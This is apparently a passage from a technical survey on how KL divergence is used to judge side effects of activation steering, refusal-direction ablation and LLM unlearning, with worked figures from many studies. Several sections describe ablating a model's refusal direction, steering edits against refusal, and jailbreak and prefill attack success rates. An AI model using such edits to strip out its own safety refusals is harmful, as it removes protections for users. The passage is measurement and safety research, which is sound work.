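In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured forward KL on about two million tokens of OpenWebText while perturbing GPT-2-small's layer 6 activations. An isotropic random vector, equally likely to point in any direction, changed the predictions relatively little. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. When they drew random vectors with the same pattern of variation and used the difference between two of them, the KL was higher than for an isotropic vector of the same length. The difference between two real activations, taken from unrelated positions in the corpus, gave almost the same result as the difference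 between these matched random vectors.

The choice of random vectors for comparison has already changed one conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions that researchers hope to interpret individually. Wes Gurnee found earlier that replacing an activation with this approximation changed the predictions far more than moving it an equal distance in an isotropic random direction, and he called such errors pathological. Most of the excess disappeared at layer 6 when the comparison used the more realistic random vectors, although the results varied considerably between layers.

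Turner and colleagues used an isotropic vector as their random comparison. If isotropic vectors disturb the model less than other random vectors, then a steering vector with an even lower KL disturbs it remarkably little. But "Anger" minus "Calm" is a difference between two real activations, and in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment such differences disturbed the model more than isotropic vectors did. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found GPT-2 more sensitive to perturbations toward activations that the model itself produces than to random ones.

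The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Lee and Heimersheim edited every position in a much smaller model, while Turner and colleagues edited only the first few positions and tested dozens of prompts. "Anger" and "Calm" are also single words from the same category, so the difference between their activations may affect next-token predictions less than the difference between activations from two random web pages. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

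Li and colleagues found a lower KL for random directions than for the difference of means (0.02 against 0.27), the reverse of the anger result. But the pushes they compared can differ in length. Each push is twenty standard deviations along its direction, so it is longer where activations vary more. For small edits, KL grows with the square of the length, so a push 3.7 times as long would be enough to explain the gap.

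Even a perfect match in length would leave a problem. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add vectors to the final activation, just before the model computes its logits, where the effect is easy to calculate. If the last step multiplies an activation by a matrix W, adding u changes the logits by Wu, and

KL ≤ ½ ‖Wu‖² ≤ ½ s² ‖u‖²

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and s is the most that W can stretch any vector. The length therefore sets a ceiling on the KL but no floor, since even a very long vector has no effect if it shifts every logit equally. Entesari and colleagues accordingly penalize a steering vector by its estimated KL and not by its length.

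### Unrelated text and the wedding vector

For unrelated text, Turner and colleagues used perplexity. They asked GPT-4 for a long summary of trends in the wedding industry and another of trends in shipping, split both into sentences, and compared perplexity with and without the " weddings" vector.

The result depended heavily on the layer. At a coefficient of 1, adding the vector before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, a sign that the model was putting wedding words where they did not belong. Adding it between layers 10 and 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping ones. The perplexity curves for a Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a vegan banana bread recipe had the same shape as those for the shipping text.

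Damage also depended on the coefficient. At layer 6, larger coefficients sharply raised perplexity on shipping text, while at layer 16, damage appeared only above about 3. Some of the team's own demonstrations used larger coefficients, and they acknowledged that these probably degraded the model. The coefficient at which damage begins also varies by vector. At layer 20, one wedding vector produced broken sentences at 100, while the anger vector still produced coherent text at 2,000, and the team could not say why.

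Steering worked best at layer 6, which is within the range of layers where the vector made predictions of shipping text worse. In a separate test, the team generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer and counted those that contained a wedding-related word. At layer 6, over 90% did, compared with about 2% for the unedited model, and the share declined at later layers.

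The team compared the vector, applied at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1, with putting the word " weddings" in front of each sentence.

| Perplexity relative to the unedited model | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepended word | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The steering vector and the extra word lowered perplexity on wedding text by similar amounts, but the extra word raised it by 13% on unrelated text. The team ran this test to find out whether a steering vector works like a hidden extra word, and the difference suggests it doesn't. The result doesn't show that steering has fewer side effects than prompting in general, because a stray word at the start of a sentence is a clumsy prompt that the team said no prompt engineer would use.

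Turner and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, using 300,000 documents sampled from OpenWebText. Half contained at least one of nine wedding-related words. They grouped the documents by how often those words appeared. The more often the words appeared, the more the vector improved the model's predictions. On documents with none of the words, average performance stayed about the same.

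An unchanged average could still hide large shifts for particular words, so they also looked at individual tokens. They recorded the log-probability that each model gave to every actual token in 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens. They then averaged the change for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times. For most tokens, the average changes roughly followed a normal distribution, but both tails were heavier, especially the upper one. The token "bride" became about five times as probable, " wedding" nearly three times and "married" more than twice. The largest declines were smaller and had no obvious theme. "Image" lost about 31% of its probability and "Apple" about 26%.

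Two of the tokens that gained most were unrelated to weddings. "OG" became 2.4 times as probable and "08" twice as probable. Turner and colleagues guess that the model stores them in directions that overlap with wedding-related ones. The unedited model typically gave "OG" a probability of around one in 80,000 even where it was the correct next token, so more than doubling that has almost no effect on KL. Each figure also averages contexts where the token's probability rose with contexts where it fell, so the figures don't fully describe the changes in probability.

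They also checked factual knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences with the last word missing, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove". For various values of K, they counted how often the expected word was among the model's K most probable tokens. The wedding vector barely changed these counts. This is useful evidence that the model retained common facts, but the test covers only one-token answers and doesn't detect changes in probability that leave the expected word in the top K.

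Steering looks worse when it is measured on text that the steered models write themselves. Turner and colleagues used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to shift the sentiment of film reviews on OPT, an open model from Meta, and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured the fluency of the results by their perplexity under another language model. Steering OPT from positive to negative raised this perplexity from 9.0 to 24.2, and for Llama 3 it rose from 5.8 to 8.6. Some of this rise is probably unavoidable, because an abrupt change of sentiment makes any continuation more surprising. The vector and the models also differ from those in the wedding tests, so the results don't contradict each other. But perplexity on fixed text, such as the shipping summary, doesn't guarantee that a steered model will write fluently.

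### When perplexity improves on everything

Another test from the GPT-2-XL work shows why perplexity and KL can support different conclusions. The team collected 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet, then steered the model with a vector for " worst", which they expected to make the negative reviews more probable.

The vector lowered perplexity on negative reviews by up to about 4%. At nearly every layer after the fourth, it also lowered perplexity on neutral reviews and, to a lesser extent, on positive ones. The team saw this as evidence that the vector was not destroying the model's capabilities. They also noted that it affected unrelated text more than the wedding vector did, and was more disruptive in that sense.

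Both readings are reasonable. Lower perplexity on positive reviews is some evidence against damage, but it also proves that the predictions changed there, since identical predictions would give identical perplexity. For instance, the vector may have made GPT-2 give higher probability to the language of restaurant reviews in general, which would lower perplexity on all three groups. Every perplexity figure would then have improved, but an edit meant to act only on negative reviews would have affected the other groups too, and KL would have been above zero on all three.

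### Positions left out of the measurement

In their perplexity tests, Turner and colleagues excluded the positions where they had added the vector. Only predictions from later tokens counted.

They had found strange predictions at the edited positions. When they added a " wedding" vector at the end of "I went up to my friend and said", the model's most probable next tokens included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", none of which makes sense there. They suggest this happens because an edit to the last position leaves the model no later tokens in which to recover.

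Leaving those positions out was reasonable for their method. It normally edits the start of the prompt, where the next token is already fixed, so the model never chooses a word from the odd predictions. The exclusion would make no sense for Inference-Time Intervention, which edits every token, including those the model writes. KL measurements from the two kinds of edit are therefore hard to compare, even on the same corpus. Adding a vector to only a few early tokens also gives it fewer chances to disturb the rest of the text.

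The team also scored sentences separately instead of whole documents because most tokens in a long text are far from the edited positions. Averaging over all of them could have hidden damage near the start.

### Comparing edits on the same text

KL can convincingly rank two edits to the same model when it is measured on the same text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, editing single coordinates produced more truthful answers than editing selected heads, 55% against 45%. But KL on web text was 1.95 with the coordinate edit and 0.27 with the head edit, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Cross-entropy gives the same ranking, since perplexity rose to about 55 with the coordinate edit and 11 with the head edit. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share implies that the coordinate edit also did more harm to the answers, about 71% of which were informative, compared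 with 94% for the head edit.

That agreement is not guaranteed. In the experiment with 5% of the questions, Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights to favour true answers over false ones. The fine-tuned model had a KL of only 0.01 on OpenWebText, compared with 0.40 for the activation edit, and was almost as truthful, at 47% compared with 49%. However, they had kept its KL low by alternating this training with further training on OpenWebText, the corpus they used to measure KL. Despite its lower KL, the fine-tuned model gave more uninformative answers. The combined scores imply that informative answers fell from about 97% to 77% after fine-tuning, but only to 89% with the activation edit.

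## KL as a threshold and as a budget for choosing edits

Li and colleagues weighed KL informally against several other scores when they chose the strength of their truthfulness edit. Later researchers gave KL a fixed role. Some discard any edit whose KL exceeds a limit, some train a model to keep KL low, and some adjust every edit to the same KL before comparing their effects.

### The 0.1 cut-off

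The best-known limit comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They looked for one direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Their method produces a candidate for every layer at each of several token positions at the end of the prompt, which gives well over a hundred candidates for the 32-layer Llama-3 8B. They ablated each candidate and measured the mean KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation on 32 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". They discarded any candidate with a mean KL of 0.1 or more. Among those that also met two other conditions, they kept the one whose ablation best achieved the intended effect.

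They measured KL only at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply, so the whole measurement consists of 32 next-token distributions. An edit's effect is often large at that position. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that KL peaks in the first few tokens of a steered Gemma model's replies. But the rule does not limit the edit's effect on later tokens.

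If the figure is in nats, a mean KL of 0.1 still allows the probability of a given set of first tokens to change by up to 22 percentage points on average. A candidate could pass with a KL of 3 nats on one of the 32 prompts if it barely changed the model's output on the other 31. The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected for 13 models had KL values from 0.014 (Qwen 14B) to 0.092 (Llama-2 13B).

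Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) also adopted the 0.1 threshold in *From Directions to Cones*, where they searched for sets of directions that control whether a model calls a simple factual statement true. They ablated the directions and measured KL on 200 Alpaca prompts unlikely to raise factual disputes, such as requests to summarize or rewrite a text. They rejected any set containing a direction with a KL above the threshold, and reported mean KLs of 0.026 to 0.045 for four models.

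The two studies may not have applied the same standard, though. Yu and colleagues describe their check as a version of their training penalty, which compares predictions over 30-token continuations. A limit of 0.1 allows an average of about 0.0033 nats per token if their KL is summed over the continuation, but 0.1 nats per token if it is averaged.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) extended the rule from ablation to steering vectors. They tested five steering methods on three models, trying many layers and, for the methods that add a vector, several strengths. For each method, they discarded every setting with a mean last-token KL above 0.1 on Alpaca prompts and kept the most effective of the rest.

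### Whether anything justifies 0.1

Arditi and colleagues explain that the condition removes directions whose ablation significantly changes the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. They don't explain why they set the threshold at 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.2. Yu and colleagues cite them as precedent for the number, and Siu and colleagues cite them for the rule, but neither group gives a separate argument for 0.1.

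Siu and colleagues provide evidence that a limit is useful. They repeated their selection without the KL filter and measured how far each edit shifted scores on safety tests it was not meant to affect. Removing the filter made the edits against refusal and hallucination more effective, but it often more than doubled these unintended shifts. Some of that increase probably comes from choosing stronger edits, which is what the filter is supposed to prevent. They compared a limit of 0.1 with no limit, so the results can't show whether 0.1 is better than any other value.

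Edits that pass the filter can still have sizeable side effects. With the filter on, the unintended shifts in Llama-3.1-8B exceeded 10 percentage points for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgements. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points.

Siu and colleagues also tried replacing the filter with a condition that applies the edit only to prompts whose activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered edits. It worked less well for bias because the bias prompts resembled the Alpaca prompts used to set the condition, so the edit often acted when it should not have.

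*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a different purpose and uses a cut-off 120 times as high. It steers a model from one concept to another, such as from Hawaii to Oklahoma, and rejects attempts with a forward KL of 12 or more at a single position. According to the paper, an edit at that level disrupts the predictions too much for any target to survive. If an attempt at strength 20 exceeds the cut-off, the procedure fits a straight line to KL at two strengths, finds the strength at which the line reaches 12, and tries again at 80% of that strength. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 4, the line reaches 12 at strength 16, so the next attempt uses strength 12. A straight line makes sense for edits this strong because KL grows with the square of the strength only when edits are weak.

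The value of 12 has a clearer basis than 0.1 because it relates KL to whether steering can still succeed. But it is not a guide to side effects, since an edit with a KL of 11 could make a model useless on that text and still pass.

### Training a model against KL

A cut-off can only choose among existing edits. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, instead trained the model so that steering vectors would disturb it less. They call the method KL-then-steer. Its training loss is the average of

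KL(steered(x) || original(x))

over ordinary requests x and randomly drawn steering vectors. The first distribution comes from the model in training with a vector added, and the second from the original model without one. This is reverse KL.

They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. For most small batches, they built a steering vector from sentences about a bad concept, such as crime or anger, and a harmless one, such as tennis, and scaled it by a random amount in either direction. They used no vector for one batch in eight, which helped the model keep its normal behaviour without steering. After training, they steered the model with a different vector, which encourages harmless answers.

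This could have taught the model to ignore steering vectors altogether, but steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the difference between jailbreaks and the training requests. The method therefore depends on the fact that KL can be low on one kind of text without being low on another.

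They judged the results by attack success and by MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 scores a model's answers out of 10. They measured attack success with ordinary jailbreaks and with a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
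|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of −0.75, the two models resist attacks equally well, but the trained one scores half a point higher on MT-Bench. At −0.5, steering lowers the original model's score by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. The training reduces the side effects but doesn't remove them, since steering at −0.75 still lowers the trained model's score by almost 1.5 points.

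The gain in safety is also modest. At −0.5, the trained model lets through 13% fewer jailbreaks than the original model without steering. The paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction, comes from combining KL-then-steer with further safety training.

The benefit carried over to a purpose the training had not targeted. Stickland and colleagues steered the same model against sycophancy, measured by how often it chose the answer the user suggested. At a strength of −1, it chose the suggested answer 35% of the time and the correct one 41% of the time. At the same strength, the original model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time and the correct one 37% of the time, and its MT-Bench score was lower (6.45 against 6.61). Since the training loss did not include MT-Bench, these MT-Bench scores are better evidence of preserved ability than a low KL on more UltraChat conversations would be.

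Entesari and colleagues put the penalty on the steering vectors and leave the model's weights alone. For each prompt, they search for vectors that maximize

reward − λ · KL(steered || unsteered)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and the KL covers whole answers written by the steered model. Estimating how this KL responds to a change in the vectors is noisy, because changing one token changes all the text after it. They therefore use the square rule for small edits, with the Fisher information estimated once from the unsteered model's answers, and prove that for small vectors the rule gives nearly the right slope. The method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

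However, this penalty doesn't measure specificity, because it applies to the same prompt that the vectors are meant to affect and so counts both wanted and unwanted changes. The KL-then-steer penalty can favour specific effects because it applies only to requests that steering shouldn't affect.

### Comparing directions at equal KL

A third use of KL is to make a comparison fair. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best one for steering. They compared directions at the same mean forward KL,

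K = (1/200) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) || p₁(·|x))

where x runs over 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2, and p₀ and p₁ are the next-token distributions after x without and with the edit.

They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. For each concept, they started from the mean difference Δμ, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This is a common choice of steering vector but often a mediocre detector, because activations may vary widely along it for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good detector gives less weight to such variation. They covered the range between the two with the family

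w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, I is the identity matrix, and w has length one.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with Δμ = (1, 1) and variances within each class of 9 and 1. With λ near zero, w is proportional to (1/9, 1), so it relies almost entirely on the less variable dimension. With λ = 100, w is proportional to (1/109, 1/101), which is nearly the direction of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension, which is 5 in this example.

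To steer, they replaced an activation h with h + a‖h‖w, so a = 0.1 pushes it by a tenth of its length. They tested each direction at six strengths and recorded both K and the steering effect. The common budget was the K that the mean difference produced at a = 0.1, or at 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations are far longer. Few directions produced exactly this K at a tested strength, so they interpolated the effect in √K, which grows roughly in proportion to strength for small edits. For example, suppose one strength gives K = 0.0009 with an effect of 0.3, and the next gives K = 0.0036 with an effect of 0.6. The values of √K are 0.03 and 0.06. A budget of K = 0.0016 gives √K = 0.04, a third of the way between them, so the estimated effect is 0.4.

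In all three models, detection worked best with λ near τ, while steering worked best closer to the mean difference. With λ near τ, a random text with the concept scored above a random text without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% along the mean difference.

For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect as the change in how much more probable the model made a true answer than the most probable false one. At equal K, the direction at λ = τ had 21% of the mean difference's effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Within the KL budget, the push along detector directions could be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the push along the mean difference, but their cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. If only the part of the push along the mean difference mattered, they would have 33% to 38% of its effect on truthfulness, which roughly fits Llama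 and Qwen but is much too low for Gemma.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions in between were 27% to 56% better. This was partly because the detector used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts were short. When both used the same texts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect on sentiment.

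The size of the truthfulness gap also depends on the prompts. When a similar control removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts, the mean difference's effect in Gemma fell by two thirds, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 30% better than the mean difference. Although the percentages at equal K changed with the prompts, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

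The choice of budget mattered less. The best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every case when the same results were read at a quarter of the original K and at four times that K. This suggests that comparisons among weak edits don't depend much on the budget, but even the largest budget was only about 0.01 nats, so the check doesn't cover stronger edits.

### What equal KL leaves open

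In the same study, Sadeghi and Becker directly tested how much behaviour can differ at the same KL. They asked the three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and sampled five further answers to each question. A wrong answer counted as an uncertain error if none of the six answers was correct and at most two of the samples repeated it. It counted as a confident error if at least four did. They then steered the models toward "unknown", using the difference between average activations on questions without a correct answer and questions with one, and compared this with steering in a random direction at the same K.

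| Change in the share of "I don't know" answers, in points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, chosen direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, chosen direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, chosen direction | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The random direction tests whether any edit would change uncertain answers, and it changed them by up to 9 points. The chosen direction changed them far more at the same KL divergence on neutral text, which is good evidence that its effect depends on the specific direction.

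The table also shows that limiting KL on neutral text does little to constrain behaviour on other text. In Llama, the budget was 0.0012 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the edit can have changed the probability of any next-token event after those 200 sentences by at most 2.4 points on average. On uncertain errors, the same edit changed the outcome by 44 points, which is the kind of gap Sadeghi and Becker warn about.

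A single random direction is a limited control because it may have effects of its own. In one experiment reported in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another, compared with no steering. The directions in that experiment weren't matched by KL.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a mean-difference vector and compared it with hundreds of random directions. They adjusted every direction until its forward KL on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, a budget roughly fifty times as large as those of Sadeghi and Becker. They measured each direction's effect as the change in the model's preference between two fixed answers. On average, 320 directions drawn at random from the whole activation space had 26.5% of the mean-difference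 vector's effect, and none had a larger effect than that vector.

They also tested 640 random directions that were more likely to resemble the chosen vector. Half were random combinations of the eight directions in which activations vary most. The other half were computed from the same pairs of examples as the chosen vector, with the members of each pair swapped at random. Grouping all 960 directions by their cosine with the chosen vector shows how much the effect varied while KL stayed almost fixed.

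| Average cosine with the chosen vector | Number of directions | Average effect, relative to the chosen vector |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

For small edits, Luo and colleagues explain this with the approximation

change in score ≈ √(2K) · (v·g) / √(v·Fv)

where v is the direction, g is the direction in activation space that raises the behaviour score fastest, and F is the Fisher information on the neutral prompts. Fixing K fixes only the first factor. The rest depends on how well the direction lines up with the behaviour, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

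The table also shows a limit of comparing the chosen vector with random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular to it. Beating them shows that the chosen vector is better than a nearly perpendicular one, but a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to it would have most of the same effect. The pattern comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues didn't plan the analysis in advance.

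Matching edits by their KL on neutral text can systematically favour one of them, as happened with the angle-dependent rotations that Sadeghi and Becker tested. For sentiment in Llama, the rotation toward an intermediate direction acted at an average of 3% of full strength on neutral sentences and 32% on the task text, so the KL budget allowed a much larger rotation on the task text. For truthfulness, where the imbalance was smaller, intermediate directions appeared to steer better than the mean difference, by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker caution against taking these gains at face value.

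### Choosing by KL biases the reported KL

When KL is used to choose an edit, the KL measured during selection tends to underestimate the chosen edit's true KL. Estimates from a small set of prompts are noisy, and an edit is more likely to be chosen if the noise lowers its estimated KL.

Suppose that many candidate edits each have a true mean KL of 0.12, and that estimates from 32 prompts have a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are normally distributed, about 16% of the candidates will have estimates below a cut-off of 0.1 by chance. Their estimates will average 0.09, but their true KL is still 0.12, so all of them should have been rejected.

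The bias can be larger when researchers keep the edit with the lowest KL. If 20 edits all have a true KL of 0.05, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 0.01, the lowest estimate will average about 0.031. In practice, the errors are usually correlated, because researchers test all the edits on the same prompts and many of the edits are similar. This correlation reduces the bias but rarely eliminates it.

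Arditi and colleagues report KL for their selected directions on the same 32 prompts they used to select them. This matters most for values near the cut-off of 0.1. The directions for Gemma 7B (0.091) and Llama-2 13B (0.092) might exceed it on new prompts, while Qwen 14B's direction (0.014) would almost certainly have passed on any similar set. They did not favour directions with a lower KL once these had passed the cut-off, so there is little reason to expect a large bias in the values far below it.

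Yu and colleagues used KL on Alpaca text twice before reporting it. Their training loss had terms for making the model say "Yes" to false statements and "No" to true ones, and a penalty for forward KL on Alpaca instructions. They then applied the 0.1 cut-off, also on Alpaca. Their reported means are all below half the cut-off, so the cut-off probably had little influence on them. The penalty matters more because it specifically lowered KL on Alpaca instructions. If the 200 test prompts were not used in training, their KL is a fair estimate for such instructions, but KL may be higher on news articles or computer code. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model had the same problem.

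Comparisons at equal KL have a subtler version of this bias. If the KL measured on the 200 neutral sentences is, by chance, 20% below a direction's true KL, matching will allow that direction a true KL 25% above the budget. The edit will then be about 12% too strong, because strength grows with the square root of KL. Someone who picks the best of many directions will tend to pick one whose KL was underestimated.

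To test whether an intermediate direction beat the mean difference, Sadeghi and Becker chose it on one half of their held-out questions or reviews and measured its effect on the other half, requiring a gain of at least 10%. This prevents a lucky choice of task questions from deciding the result, but they set the strength on the same neutral sentences for both halves. Luo and colleagues also set each direction's strength on neutral prompts only, without looking at its effect on behaviour. That protects their estimate of the effect, but the KL is still not an independent measurement because they adjusted the strength until the KL was near 0.1.

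Researchers can get an unbiased estimate of KL by choosing the edit and its strength on one set of texts, then measuring KL once on a fresh set. Running a few hundred more prompts takes little computation. The estimate is unbiased only if the result doesn't influence the choice of edit. A researcher who sees a high value and picks another edit needs a new set, because the fresh one has become part of the selection.

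## KL in unlearning

Unlearning researchers use KL divergence as a training penalty, as a measure of distance from the original model, and as a measure of distance from a model retrained without the forget set. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### A penalty during training

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, so each step makes the unwanted answers less probable. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried it on the small model OPT-1.3B, using harmful questions and answers. After about 1,000 batches the model stopped giving harmful answers, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss on an unwanted answer can rise without limit.

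Yao and colleagues' remedy was a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. In its basic form, the loss that training minimizes is

L = −CE(forget set) + λ · KL(original || current), measured on the retain set

where CE is cross-entropy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yao and colleagues also added a third term that trains the model to answer harmful questions with random, unrelated text. They sum the KL over the tokens of each answer and leave out those of the prompt.

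The penalty allows a high KL on the retain set if cross-entropy on the forget set rises enough to offset it. If the penalty's weight λ is 1, a change that raises cross-entropy on the forget set by 2 nats and KL on the retain set by 1 nat lowers the loss, so training favours it. If λ is 3, the same change raises the loss. By contrast, the 0.1 cut-off for refusal directions rejects any edit with a higher KL.

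The penalty soon became a standard baseline. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues trained models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. One of their four baselines combined gradient ascent with KL on the retained authors, averaged per token. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition on removing sensitive content, and the benchmark *LUME* (2025) both adopted it. Wu and Zhou use the penalty with four different forget losses and describe forward KL as the standard choice. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says such penalties limit how far the model's parameters drift, but they do so only indirectly, because the weights can change a great deal without changing predictions on the retain set.

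An alternative to KL is ordinary training on the retain set, which trains the model to predict the tokens that occur in the text. Yao and colleagues found that this did not preserve normal behaviour well and that KL worked best. Later evidence is less favourable to KL. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both options on Llama 2 7B and a collection of BBC news articles, using gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO's forget loss flattens out once the unwanted answers have become improbable.

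| Retain term | Forgotten knowledge left, gradient ascent | Retained knowledge, gradient ascent | Forgotten knowledge left, NPO | Retained knowledge, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty | 27.1 | 23.1 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 28.9 | 34.2 | 46.1 | 38.6 |

With gradient ascent, ordinary training kept much more of the retained knowledge than a KL penalty did, for about the same amount of forgetting. With NPO, it kept more of both the retained knowledge and the knowledge meant to be forgotten, so neither option is clearly better. The retained-knowledge score may also favour ordinary training, which teaches the model the retained articles again, while a KL penalty only trains it to predict them as well as before. The table does clearly show that some retain term is necessary, since the models without one lost everything.

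### What forward and reverse KL penalize

Yao and colleagues chose forward KL because it forces the unlearned model to assign probability to every output the original might have produced. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a retained question with "She" half the time, "The" almost as often, and a blank line very rarely. Forward KL heavily penalizes an unlearned model that nearly stops using "The", while reverse KL heavily penalizes one that often produces a blank line.

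| First token | Original | Drops "The" | Adds blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| The | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Blank line | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1.57 nats | 0.32 nats |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.62 nats | 0.82 nats |

Forward KL is fairly low for the model that gives a blank answer almost a third of the time. It is nearly five times higher for the model that drops "The", although a user would probably never notice the difference. Reverse KL ranks the two models in the opposite order. A forward KL penalty therefore protects what the original model used to say but is weaker against new behaviour, such as the blank or nonsensical output that gradient ascent tends to introduce.

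### Replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, replaced KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gives the same value whichever order the two distributions are in, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The unlearning method JensUn uses JSD to train the model toward the fixed reply "No idea" on the forget set and to penalize divergence from the original model on the retain set.

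Their theoretical argument concerns the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The total size of the gradient on the model's logits is 2(1 − q) if the forget loss is KL, and q(1 − q) · ln((1 + q)/q) if it is JSD. At q = 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007, so the KL gradient is almost 300 times as large. The retain penalty has no gradient at this point because the current model is still identical to the original, so nothing opposes the large changes that KL makes at first. Singh and colleagues observed that answer quality fell early in such training and never recovered.

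The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with 100 questions to forget about five historical events, such as the Cod Wars, and 100 held-out questions about related events. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all of many paraphrases of the question. The win rate is the share of 300 general prompts on which an AI judge preferred the unlearned model's answer to the original model's, with ties counting as half.

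| Model | Forget accuracy | Held-out retain accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| KL for both terms | 1.0% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

Both versions forgot almost completely, and JensUn kept the quality of general answers much closer to the original model's. Its advantage in retain accuracy is less certain because it depends on only 100 questions. Forgetting also lasted longer with JensUn. When Singh and colleagues trained the models on unrelated facts after 400 steps of unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose to 43% for the KL version but only 3% for JensUn.

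These results don't show that JSD is a better retain penalty than KL, because the two versions differ in both terms and the theoretical argument applies to the forget term. For small changes, JSD is about a quarter of KL (0.007 against 0.027 nats in the coffee example), so using it on the retain set is much like lowering λ. JSD and KL differ more when a prediction changes completely, because JSD stops growing while KL does not. A test that changed only the retain term would show whether this difference matters.

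### Distance from the original on held-out text

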